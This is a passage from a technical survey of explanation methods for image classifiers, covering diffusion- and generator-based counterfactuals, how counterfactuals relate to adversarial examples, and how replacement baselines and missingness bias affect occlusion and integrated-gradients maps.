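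The improvement over the method of Vandenhende and colleagues is small, and the test favours the new method. Zhang and colleagues drew the outlines with a segmentation model that received the marked body parts as prompts, and the first measure is higher when the cells contain those same marks. The gain in speed is clearer, since choosing cells in advance cut the total running time from 65 to 32 minutes in a separate comparison. But because the method excludes the background, it cannot reveal that a classifier recognises water birds by the water.

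### Searching among generated images

A generator is a network that has learned to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image like those in its training data. Instead of changing pixels, a method can change the code z and minimise

λ · (f(G(z)) − y′)² + d(G(z), x),

where G(z) is the generated image. For the three-region picture, an ideal generator needs only one number: G(z) = (z, 4, 2 − 2z). The original has z = 1, and the search stops at z = 0.5, which gives (0.5, 4, 1), the nearest plausible picture on the boundary. It cannot dim the background or brighten both lights, because no code produces such a picture.

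Real generators are less exact, and their output can lose other features of the original. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, tested one such method, C3LT, on faces with open and closed mouths. C3LT changed the mouth correctly but did not always preserve the person's identity.

More recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can generate new images from noise. One approach uses the classifier's gradient to push each denoising step towards the target class. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* that these gradients are unreliable because ordinary classifiers are not trained on such noisy images. DiME, an early method, therefore denoises the image fully at every step before computing the gradient. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*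 (2023) uses a diffusion model that operates on latent codes.

### Turning an attack into a visible edit

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use the diffusion model as a filter instead. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary attack but shows the classifier only filtered images:

1. Add a moderate amount of noise to the current image x′, giving √ᾱ · x′ + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε, where ε is random noise and ᾱ sets how much of the image remains.
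2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model. For small photographs of faces, this takes 5 of the model's 50 steps, so the overall structure survives. Call the result F(x′).
3. Compute the classifier's error on F(x′), counting the target label as correct, and add a penalty for the distance between x′ and the original.
4. Follow the gradient back through the classifier and all the denoising steps, and change x′ by projected gradient descent with no budget. Repeat from the first step, 50 times in all.
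5. Subtract the original from the result, widen the changed areas slightly and apply a threshold. This gives a mask of the places that may change.
6. Add noise to the result and denoise it once more. At every step, replace everything outside the mask with the original at the same noise level.

The filter removes the fine patterns that an attack would normally use, so the attack can succeed only with changes that survive denoising. The classifier stays the same. The final repainting step matters because the filter makes changes of its own, such as altering the hair when the target was a smile.

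ACE, the method of Jeanneret and colleagues, flipped at least 95 per cent of predictions on faces and driving scenes. For the smile attribute, it scored 1.27 on FID, against 3.17 for DiME. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means they are more alike. On ImageNet, with a penalty on total change, ACE flipped only 47 per cent of predictions between zebra and sorrel horse, and some of the successful edits added a stable in the background. Jeanneret and colleagues consider ImageNet counterfactuals unsolved. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) extends the method to networks that predict a quantity instead of a class.

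### Reading a region map off a counterfactual

ACE's mask is already a region map. For any counterfactual, the absolute difference from the original image shows where the image changed, and this difference image can be compared with the maps from the other two families. Unlike the counterfactual itself, the difference image doesn't show what changed, so a bright patch on a cheek could mean redder skin, a higher cheekbone or a shadow.

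A difference image can also highlight regions that the classifier ignores. For example, the three-region picture could have a fourth region with a weight of zero that, in natural pictures, always has the same brightness as region 3. Brightening only region 3 would make the picture unrealistic, so the nearest plausible alternative must brighten both by 1, and the difference image gives them equal importance. This happens even when the generator works correctly. Generators also make errors, such as the enlarged hearts that appeared unrequested in the edited chest X-rays.

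*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) checks the map by copying highlighted areas from the original back into the counterfactual and measuring how far the original prediction recovers. In the four-region picture, copying back region 3 restores 2 points of the score, region 1 restores 1.5 and region 4 restores nothing, which shows that the change to region 4 was irrelevant. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) also swaps in pixels from a paired image, to avoid the unnatural pictures that deletion creates. But the mixture can still be unnatural. In the four-region picture, restoring region 3 alone gives (0.5, 4, 0, 1), which breaks both rules.

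Sobieski and colleagues would rather limit the edit in advance. In one of their examples, an earlier method turned a jay into a bulbul by altering its head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change had flipped the label. Their method, RCSB, uses a region map to select about a tenth of the image, then has a generator refill only that area while the classifier's gradient steers it towards the target class. They also tried random areas covering 10 to 20 per cent of the image. The table shows how often the label flipped:

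| Pair of classes | ACE, total-change penalty | ACE, straight-line penalty | RCSB, selected area | RCSB, random area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 47.0% | 81.0% | 94.7% | 87.6% |
| Cheetah and cougar | 77.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 85.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 96.9% |

Sobieski and colleagues present the last column as evidence of the method's versatility, but it also weakens the explanation. If changing a random area is nearly always enough to flip the label, a flip shows that the area can hold evidence for the new class, but not that the old label depended on it. In one photograph of a cat, they could change the label to "tiger" by editing either the paws or the snout.

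### Starting from the classifier's own features

Chowdhury and colleagues object that methods with an outside generator neglect the classifier's own features and boundaries. Their method, Mirror-CFE, begins with the features z that the classifier's last layer receives. This layer computes weighted sums, so in feature space the boundary between two classes is flat. If w is the difference between the two classes' weights and b the difference between their constants, the method moves z to

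z_k = z − 2k · (w·z + b) · w / ‖w‖².

At k = 0.5 this reaches the boundary, by the same formula as a DeepFool step. At k = 1 it reaches the mirror image of z on the other side, where the two classes have swapped probabilities. Values in between give a gradual transition. (The formula printed in the paper divides by ‖w‖ only once, which is correct only when that length is 1.)

Chowdhury and colleagues then train a network to turn z_k into an image. They penalise it when its images look unreal or when the classifier reads them differently from z_k. At first they also penalised distance from the original image, but the network learned to keep the original and add invisible noise. They replaced this penalty with a "triangulation loss", which keeps the ratios of distances between images close to the corresponding ratios in feature space. An image halfway to the target class in feature space should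 therefore look about halfway there.

To detect adversarial changes, they blurred each counterfactual and checked whether it kept its new label:

| Share with the target label after blurring | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| C3LT | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Mirror-CFE, just past the boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mirror-CFE, mirror image | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

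The blur test looks too easy to pass. Chowdhury and colleagues inspected some of the images just past the boundary and judged the blood-cell example and all but one of the clothing examples adversarial. The exception was a T-shirt that grew sleeves to become a pullover. The changes became visible in the mirror images, but these lay 1.6 to 2.8 times as far from the originals. Mirror-CFE also still depends on a trained image generator, even though the classifier's features now determine what it should draw.

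Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid generators altogether, because a generator explains one black box with another. They start from images that the classifier labels as diseased, and use masking to find a small region in each that keeps this label when everything else is hidden. A stricter version also requires the label to change when the region alone is hidden. Given an image labelled healthy, the method does the following:

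1. Find the most similar diseased image and list the pixel values in its region.
2. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the position of that region or wherever a doctor chooses.
3. Move the pixels in the rectangle step by step towards the nearest values on the list, and query the classifier after each step.
4. If the label does not flip within a set distance from the original, try a larger rectangle. If it does, smooth the edges.

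The stricter version flipped the predictions for 85 per cent of 560 brain scans within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure designed to match how similar two images look to people. It flipped 67 per cent of predictions for 277 skin images within 0.48. At small distances, it did better than a diffusion model and an older type of generator. At larger distances on skin images, both generators flipped more predictions, as did pasting in the diseased region, but they often replaced most of the image.

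The method transfers brightness values but not their arrangement, so it can produce a patch as bright as a tumour without a tumour's shape. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier. If a patch no doctor would call a tumour changes the diagnosis, they have found a fault. But their results depend on a varied collection of diseased images.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets a more demanding standard. A faithful counterfactual must be realistic, nearby realistic images must also get the new label, and the change must run almost exactly along the boundary's normal. Realism can conflict with following the normal. In the three-region picture, the change to the nearest plausible boundary picture is (−0.5, 0, 1) and the normal is (3, 1, −2). Ignoring sign, their cosine similarity is 0.84, an angle of about 33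 degrees. No plausible change in that picture can do better, since all natural pictures lie on one line. The conditions also can't be checked directly for photographs, so the paper uses substitutes, such as whether the same counterfactual changes a retrained copy's prediction.

### What an alternative adds and what it costs

A counterfactual shows what change to a region would alter the prediction, while a map that only highlights the region leaves the viewer to guess. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many of the faces ACE edited from "young" to "old" had gained a frown. When they photographed someone before and after frowning, the classifier's prediction changed. Other edits suggested that the classifier treated high cheekbones as a smile. A photograph of an unsmiling person with high cheekbones confirmed this, and red make-up on the cheeks made the classifier more confident. Each test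 used only one person, but the photographs were real, so the generator could not have caused the results.

There is less evidence that counterfactuals teach people better than region maps do. Goyal and colleagues taught 26 graduate students to tell pairs of bird species apart and gave them feedback after each mistake. In the final tests, students who had seen counterfactual explanations answered 78.8 per cent correctly, against 74.3 per cent with Grad-CAM maps and 71.1 per cent with no explanation. The confidence level was only 87 per cent for the difference from no explanation and 51 per cent for the difference from Grad-CAM, so the results are inconclusive.

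One counterfactual also shows only one way to change a decision. Wachter and colleagues note that if a counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant. They recommend showing several counterfactuals.

Diffusion methods need far more preparation than removal, which works with the classifier alone. Jeanneret and colleagues trained one of their face models for 120,000 iterations on two graphics processors, and trained their driving-scene model on 10,000 images. Each explanation took about 500 passes through the diffusion model, although this was 3.6 times faster than DiME. ACE also needs the classifier's gradients. In medicine, large and well-annotated image collections are often unavailable, and if a generator is trained on too few images, they may not include the feature that would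 change the diagnosis.

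## Whether the smallest change explains or only fools

The change (−0.75, −0.25, +0.5) is the smallest that moves the three-region picture to the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues read such a change as an explanation of the label. A security researcher would call it an attack and conclude only that the classifier is easy to fool. If the security researcher is right, a boundary map shows where a classifier is weak and may have little to do with why it chose the original label.

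### One change under two names

Wachter and colleagues had remarked that adversarial examples are counterfactuals under another name. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when this is exactly true. They write Wachter's objective as

minimise (f(x + δ) − s)² + λ‖δ‖²,

where s is the target score. The weight λ is now on the distance, so a small λ does what a large one did in the last section.

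For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, let m = s − f(x) be the change in score that the search needs. The objective becomes (w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖². As in the derivation of the DeepFool step, the best δ equals t·w for some number t. That leaves

(t‖w‖² − m)² + λt²‖w‖²,

which is smallest when t(λ + ‖w‖²) = m. The change is therefore

δ = (s − f(x)) · w / (λ + ‖w‖²).

When the target is on the boundary (s = 0), this tends to −f(x) · w / ‖w‖² as λ goes to zero, which is the DeepFool step.

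The three-region picture has a score of 3.5 and ‖w‖² = 14. At λ = 1 the change is −(3.5/15) × (3, 1, −2) = (−0.7, −0.233, +0.467), which lowers the score to 0.233 but doesn't reach the boundary. The change has the same direction for every λ, so a map of it ranks the regions in the same order even when the search stops short of the boundary.

The 2021 preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues gave λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1) as the value that makes the two methods agree, but this doesn't follow from their formula. Here λ would be 14/13, which leaves a score of 0.25. The published version replaces this value with the limit λ → 0.

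The proof covers linear scores, so it holds for a neural network only as far as a linear approximation does. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore also compared the methods on three sets of tabular data: bail decisions for 10,000 defendants, incomes of 48,842 people, and 1,000 credit applications. They trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) and a small neural network on each set, then searched for changes that turned an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one. Two of the methods search through a generator's latent codes, one published as an explanation and the other as an attack. The table gives the average rank correlation between the changes, where 1 means two methods order the features identically.

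| Explanation and attack | Bail, linear | Bail, network | Income, linear | Income, network | Credit, linear | Credit, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and DeepFool | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Wachter and generator attack | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Generator explanation and DeepFool | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Generator explanation and generator attack | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

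An explanation and an attack agree closely when both use a generator or when neither does, so whether a method uses a generator matters more than whether its inventors meant to explain or to deceive. The agreement in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because both methods used the same trained generator, and Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two methods' objectives are identical when the search may change every feature. The experiments also included no images, where a change can spread over thousands of pixels.

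### Whether the new label has to be wrong

Freiesleben (2022), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the same search can produce either a counterfactual or an adversarial example. A counterfactual must be the closest input with another label, whether that label is right or wrong. An adversarial example must get a wrong label, but it only has to lie within some chosen distance of the original input.

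The argument for the first difference rests on a hypothetical classifier that is correct on every input that has a correct label. A search starting from a handwritten 3 could find a similar-looking 9, which would be a counterfactual. But no image could fool this classifier, so it would have no adversarial examples.

The second difference matters because people read a counterfactual as a list of causes. If a loan applicant sees an alternative that is slightly further away than necessary because it also changes their gender, they will think gender affected the decision even if the classifier ignores it. Attacks often overshoot the minimum change, so many of the alternatives they find are not counterfactuals by this standard. Freiesleben considers this the less important difference, because an alternative that is slightly too far away may still be a useful explanation.

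Neither difference determines whether a boundary perturbation explains anything. If an invisible pattern makes a classifier label a photograph of a cat as a "dog", the altered image is an adversarial example because the label is wrong. If it is also the closest image with another label, it is a counterfactual too. Wrong labels have causes in the input, just as correct ones do. In Freiesleben's example of an attack, someone gets a loan by declaring two more pets than they have. Anyone auditing the bank's classifier would want to know that pets affect its decisions.

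The criterion is also hard to apply when the true label of the altered input is unclear. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label, either because experts disagree or because the input is unrealistic, and that by definition such inputs cannot be adversarial. The boundary point (0.25, 3.75, 0.5) in the three-region example is a picture that never occurs. Moving slightly past the boundary gives it the label B, but no fact about natural pictures makes B wrong, so the output of a standard attack does not count as adversarial here. Similarly, an X-ray edited across the boundary belongs to no patient, so nobody can order another test to check for the disease.

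Such cases should become more common as classifiers improve. A good digit classifier's boundary between 4 and 9 should pass through digits that people also find ambiguous. Freiesleben's criterion works best for ordinary photograph classifiers, where the smallest change is invisible and the original label clearly still applies.

Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels can be expensive or unknown, and suggests defining an adversarial change as one that alters something causally irrelevant, such as the number of pets. This definition avoids the need to label the altered input, but it requires at least part of a causal model, and Freiesleben doubts that causal models are suited to describing individual pixels.

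### Why pixel gradients leave the natural images

Many researchers distrust the smallest change for a geometric reason. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) treats them as lying close to a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The training images all lie near this surface, so training constrains how the classifier's score varies along it but hardly constrains how it varies away from it. Most directions in pixel space lead away from the surface, so a search that follows the pixel gradient soon leaves the natural images.

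In the three-region example, the natural pictures lie on a line with direction (1, 0, −2). The weights (3, 1, −2) split into (1.4, 0, −2.8) along this line and (1.6, 1, 0.8) at right angles to it. The DeepFool step lowers the score by 3.5, of which 2.45 comes from moving along the line and 1.05 from leaving it. Only two independent directions lead off the line in this example, while a photograph has many thousands that lead away from the natural pictures.

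Dombrowski and colleagues instead follow the gradient of f(G(z)) with respect to the latent code z of a generator G. To see what this does to the image, let J be the table of slopes of the image's pixels with respect to the code. By the chain rule, a small step of size η moves the image by

η · J Jᵀ ∇f,

while an ordinary step moves it by η · ∇f. In the example G(z) = (z, 4, 2 − 2z), so J is (1, 0, −2) and Jᵀ∇f = 3 + 4 = 7. Lowering the score moves the picture along −7 × (1, 0, −2), and it stays on the line.

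The surface that real images lie on has some thickness. Suppose the images vary by about 1 unit in one direction and 0.01 in another, and a one-unit change in the generator's code produces a change of the matching size in each direction. J enters the formula twice, so the slope is multiplied by 1 in the first direction and by 0.0001 in the second. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the movement off the surface vanishes as the surface gets thinner, provided the generator is a well-trained normalizing flow, a reversible network that gives every image exactly one code. They prove a similar result for other generators under stronger assumptions, including that the generator can produce all natural images.

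The first test used points along a helix in three dimensions, with one class on the upper half and the other on the lower. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 when the search followed the ordinary gradient and 0.01 when it followed the latent gradient.

Two searches, one over pixels and one over a latent space, altered images to change a classifier's prediction from 4 to 9, from not blond to blond, and from a healthy chest X-ray to one with an enlarged heart. The latent search changed mainly the gap at the top of the 4, the hair and the centre of the chest. The pixel search reached the same 99 per cent confidence with changes that looked like noise. Simpler classifiers, trained separately, gave the new label more often to images from the latent search than to those from the pixel search. In another test, the pixel search made a pedestrian-counting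 network mark heads where nobody was standing, but misled a second counting network much less.

This is good evidence that the latent search produces images with recognisable signs of the new label, but weaker evidence that the first classifier relied on those signs. An edit that changes every feature typical of blond people will also change a second classifier's prediction, whichever of those features the first one used.

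Staying near the natural images also requires more than a generator. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) points out that with diffusion and flow models, changing the starting code keeps the result on the learned surface, but steering the image at intermediate steps may not. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) warns that a latent search can reach codes where the generator extrapolates beyond its training data. Its method penalizes movement more heavily where the generator is uncertain.

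Even an image on the surface can be adversarial. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples almost always leave the surface, but also constructs some that stay on it. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that a powerful generator gives a search enough freedom to find adversarial images that stay on the surface.

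Their own method, PCG, first generates a path of images from the original to a real example of the target class. It measures each step by how much a robust network's internal features change, and adjusts the path to keep these changes small. It then moves the endpoint closer to the original while keeping the new label.

Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four other latent searches on animal faces. All five flipped between 92 and 98 per cent of the labels, so the flip rate hardly separates them. The researchers also scored whether the results landed among real images of the target class, where a positive score means they did. PCG scored 0.74, and the plain latent gradient of Dombrowski and colleagues scored −0.14. The comparison used StyleGAN2, a type of generator for which the theorem about flows needs its stronger assumptions, so the result doesn't refute the theorem. The measure also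 uses a robust network's features, which suits PCG because it is built on such features.

A more basic problem with PCG is that it explains an ordinary classifier but measures similarity with a robust one. If the ordinary classifier relies on faint patterns that the robust one ignores, PCG will steer the explanation away from them.

### Invisible patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers do rely on such patterns, and for a good reason: the patterns predict the right answer. They define a feature as any number φ(x) computed from an image, scaled to average zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that

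E[y · φ(x)] > 0.

A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to every image. Otherwise, it is non-robust.

Suppose a classifier sorts two-pixel pictures into classes A and B. Pixel 1 is bright in 90 per cent of A pictures and dark in 90 per cent of B pictures. Pixel 2 has a brightness of 0.501 in every A picture and 0.499 in every B picture. A classifier trained only for accuracy should use pixel 2, because that pixel always identifies the class. If it does, and ignores pixel 1, the smallest change that flips an A picture to B darkens pixel 2 by a little over 0.001. This change is too small to see and looks like a trick, but a map of it correctly marks the only pixel the classifier uses.

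Showing the viewer a typical B picture instead would give them an entirely realistic alternative but a false explanation. Both pixels have changed, but only the change in pixel 1 is visible, so the viewer would conclude that pixel 1 decided the label.

To find out whether real photographs contain features like pixel 2, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs:

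1. Take a training image and choose a new label for it at random.
2. Add a small adversarial change that makes an ordinary classifier predict the new label.
3. Store the altered image with the new label. A person would still see a dog, for example, now labelled "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on nothing else.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

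The new network classified the unaltered photographs with good accuracy. It could not have learned this from the visible content of the training images, because their new labels were random. The adversarial changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. If the changes had been meaningless noise, unlike anything in natural images, the network would have had nothing to learn from.

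In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they kept mainly the features a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier that was accurate and fairly robust. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new classifier had a different architecture, so the images were not just passing on the first network's weights.

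If this is right, an explanation that shows only what people can see makes the classifier look better than it is. Ilyas and colleagues criticize methods that impose assumptions about what an explanation should look like for this reason. The criticism would apply to smooth masks, the robust distance in PCG and attacks filtered by a diffusion model. They conclude that explanations can't be both readable and faithful unless the classifier is trained differently.

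People may be able to recognize some of the patterns, however. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give each one. They did well above chance on most of the images.

Not every adversarial change contains a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names another possible source in its title. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap. A change that exploited this overlap could activate one feature through another, and would reveal more about how the network stores features than about anything in the photograph. A faint pattern returned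 by DeepFool therefore does not by itself show whether it contains a useful feature or has some other source, such as superposition.

The conflict is milder for robust models. Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on anything that a small change can reverse, so the smallest change that flips the prediction has to alter something more substantial. Zaher and colleagues cite several studies in which robust models gave meaningful counterfactuals, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that gradient and boundary maps nearly coincide on such models. But these explanations apply to the robust model, so a hospital that uses an ordinary classifier can't learn what that classifier relies on by examining a robust one trained on the same X-rays.

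### What would settle it

The retraining experiment could be run on the output of any boundary method. A researcher would choose a random target label for each image, compute the smallest change that makes the classifier predict it, and train a new network on the altered images with those labels. Good accuracy on real photographs would mean that the changes contain predictive patterns. Accuracy at chance would suggest changes like Nakkiran's, provided the new network had enough images to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues have already run this experiment with changes of limited size, but those need not be the smallest, so the result may not hold for DeepFool.

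That would answer the question only for a whole collection of changes. A person looking at one region map wants to know whether the classifier relied on the marked pattern in this image, and a pattern can predict labels in general without having mattered here. The direct test is to neutralise the pattern in the original and see how the score changes. This is easy in the two-pixel example, where setting pixel 2 to grey (0.5) removes all the evidence the classifier uses and doing the same to pixel 1 has no effect. In a photograph, the pattern may extend over thousands of pixels that also carry visible content, so neutralising it means deciding what to put there instead.

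## How far the answer depends on what replaces the pixels

When removal replaced each region of the three-region picture, (1, 4, 0), with black, the losses in score were 3, 4 and 0. Nothing about the classifier required black. Suppose the replacement values come from (0.5, 4, 1) instead, the nearest plausible picture on the boundary, and we again swap one region at a time:

- Region 1 set to 0.5: 1.5 + 4 − 0 − 3.5 = 2, a loss of 1.5.
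- Region 2 set to 4: 3 + 4 − 0 − 3.5 = 3.5, a loss of 0.
- Region 3 set to 1: 3 + 4 − 2 − 3.5 = 1.5, a loss of 2.

Region 2 drops from first place to last. The order is now 3, 1, 2, which is what the plausible alternative gave.

The new losses add up to 3.5, the picture's score. When the score is a weighted sum, each loss is a weight times the difference between the region and its replacement, so the losses add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the picture made up entirely of replacement values. Here f(x′) is 0. The all-black picture scores −3.5, so the losses from replacing regions with black added up to 3.5 − (−3.5) = 7. The replacement therefore affects both the total and each region's share of it. In a deep network, integrated gradients' attributions still add up to f(x) − f(x′), but occlusion losses generally don't when regions interact.

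### Regions that match their replacement

Replacing a region with pixels that already look like it removes nothing, so black replacement misses dark objects, as it did with the black dog in Wang and colleagues' photograph, and white replacement misses bright ones.

In medicine, a dark area can itself be the sign of disease. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) give the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where low values can mean that the normal waves of contraction are absent. Blacking out such an area leaves the symptom in place. They ask for a replacement image that the classifier scores as about neutral for the disease, that is clinically plausible, and that stays close to the original. In the three-region example, the all-black picture fails all three conditions and (0.5, 4, 1) meets them.

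For a patient's scan, this means a healthy version of the same scan. Geiger and colleagues generated one in two ways. An autoencoder, which compresses images to a short code, searched for a healthy code using feedback from the classifier. A diffusion model produced a healthy version without consulting the classifier. They then ran integrated gradients from each replacement image and measured how much of the importance fell outside the outlined area of disease (lower is better):

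| Replacement image | Oesophagus recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| White | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred original | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| 50 training images, maps averaged | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |

None of the ordinary replacements was the best of its kind on all three. The difference between the scan and its healthy version made a worse map than integrated gradients with the healthy version as the baseline, and 87 to 97 per cent of its importance fell outside the outline. Integrated gradients weights each difference by the classifier's slopes, so it discounts unnecessary changes made by the generator.

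Geiger and colleagues also built a case where they knew the ideal replacement. They implanted tumour-shaped objects in healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect them, so the untouched scan was the exact healthy version. The maps got gradually worse as the researchers moved the baseline from that scan towards black.

The outline shows where the disease is, but a classifier may rely on other parts of the image. Some chest X-ray networks did better without the lungs than with only the lungs, and a faithful map of such a network would score badly against the outline. Also, if a hospital's marker appears in the corner of both the scan and its healthy version, the difference there is zero, so the marker gets no importance, however much the classifier's score depends on it. Region 2 above got no importance for the same reason, although blacking it out flips the label.

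The replacement can even determine which explanation method looks best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) derives the order of removal that lowers a linear score fastest. If removed pixels turn black, that order follows weight times brightness, which occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients all produce. If removal means adding random noise between 0 and 1, the order depends only on the weights, as in a gradient map. (The paper's proposition puts the highest weight first. But this noise is never negative, so it raises the score wherever the weight is positive, and the lowest weight should come first. In the three-region picture, that gives 3, 2, 1.) The paper also compares over 15 methods on a ResNet50, and their ranking under the deletion test again varies with the replacement.

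### When the image looks strange

Even if no region matched its replacement, a drop in the score after masking would still be hard to interpret. A photograph with black squares is off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the classifier was trained on. The score may drop because the mask removed evidence or because the classifier is reacting to the squares.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) shows a photograph that a network labels "freight car" with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowers this to 0.391, while greying out the background lowers it to 0.003. Taken literally, these results would mean that the surroundings matter far more than the car. Filling the same background area with realistic scenery instead of grey produced a smaller drop.

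Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named the effect missingness bias and compared two kinds of network on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, slides small filters across the image and needs a value at every pixel, so the researchers removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels by blacking them out. ViT-S, a vision transformer, turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so removing a patch only requires leaving out its token, with no replacement pixels.

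As more patches were blacked out, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its labels changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, its new labels were mostly unrelated to the picture. The transformer usually kept its label or switched to a related one. Other replacement colours gave similar results for ResNet-50. Blurring reduced this bias towards a few classes but left some images recognisable.

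The same is true of region maps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight replacement colours and found that the top-ranked regions for each pair of colours agreed little more than those of random maps. Removing LIME's top-ranked regions also flipped ResNet-50's labels about as fast as removing random ones, whereas on the transformer it flipped them clearly faster. The transformer's maps necessarily agreed perfectly across colours, because no replacement colour is used to calculate them.

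Dropping tokens explains at most part of the transformer's advantage, because the transformer also showed much less bias than ResNet-50 when the patches were blacked out. A transformer trained on whole images still receives an unusual input when half its tokens are missing, so a stable label is encouraging but doesn't prove that the removal was neutral.

Training ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random largely removed the problem. But the maps then explain the retrained network, which may use different evidence than the deployed network does.

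Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the bias in a vision transformer too, using black patches on medical images. Masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" with the tumour still visible. Their remedy leaves the network alone and adjusts its list of scores z to

Wz + b,

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. They fit both so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's original prediction for the whole image. This reduced the bias on images, text and tables, often by more than retraining did, and LIME and SHAP maps of the brain scans improved on a test of whether the top-ranked features can sustain the prediction alone.

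The correction takes little compute, but its target is the whole image's label even when the mask covers the tumour, so it can also restore a prediction after the evidence for it has been removed. Because it uses only the scores, it can't always distinguish a hidden tumour from a strange-looking image, since both can produce the same scores.

Another approach is to make the mask less conspicuous. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, fill hidden areas with random noise that has the same mean and spread as the image:

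noise = (standard Gaussian noise) × (spread of the image) + (mean of the image).

One network produces a mask for each image, and a ResNet-18 classifier trains alongside it on both masked and unmasked versions. On ImageNet, the classifier reached 68.0 per cent accuracy on masked images, against 70.2 for an ordinary ResNet-18 on whole images. The gap was larger on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 (67.0 against 75.5) and at most 2.1 points on three kinds of medical scan. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the masks scored slightly better than occlusion maps on insertion (57.5 against 57.2 per cent) and better by a wider margin on deletion, where lower is better (16.0 against 18.7). Both tests also used the fitted noise.

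The classifier behind those figures had trained on fitted noise, so they aren't evidence that the noise looks normal to an existing classifier. Noise with the right brightness and contrast still has none of the edges and textures of a real scene. Also, the network that draws the mask takes the whole image as input, so the mask's outline can carry information about the class, and a classifier trained on these masks can learn to use the outline.

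Picard and colleagues tested 11 replacements. They measured how far each one lowered the classifier's scores, to estimate how much information it removed, and how far it moved the image from the nearest training image in the network's own features. Replacements that removed more information also moved the image further from the training images. For most of the replacements, the classifier made a confident prediction even when the whole image consisted of the replacement, so a square that looks empty to a person may still affect the prediction. They proposed an image optimised to make all the inputs to the network's last layer zero. It achieved a better balance than the others between removing information and staying close to the training images, but it has to be made separately for each network.

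### Filling the hole with a generator

If strangeness is the problem, the obvious remedy is to fill the hole with something that could have been there. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the classifier's output without region r as an average over plausible contents:

p(c | image without r) = E[p(c | image without r, x̂ᵣ)],

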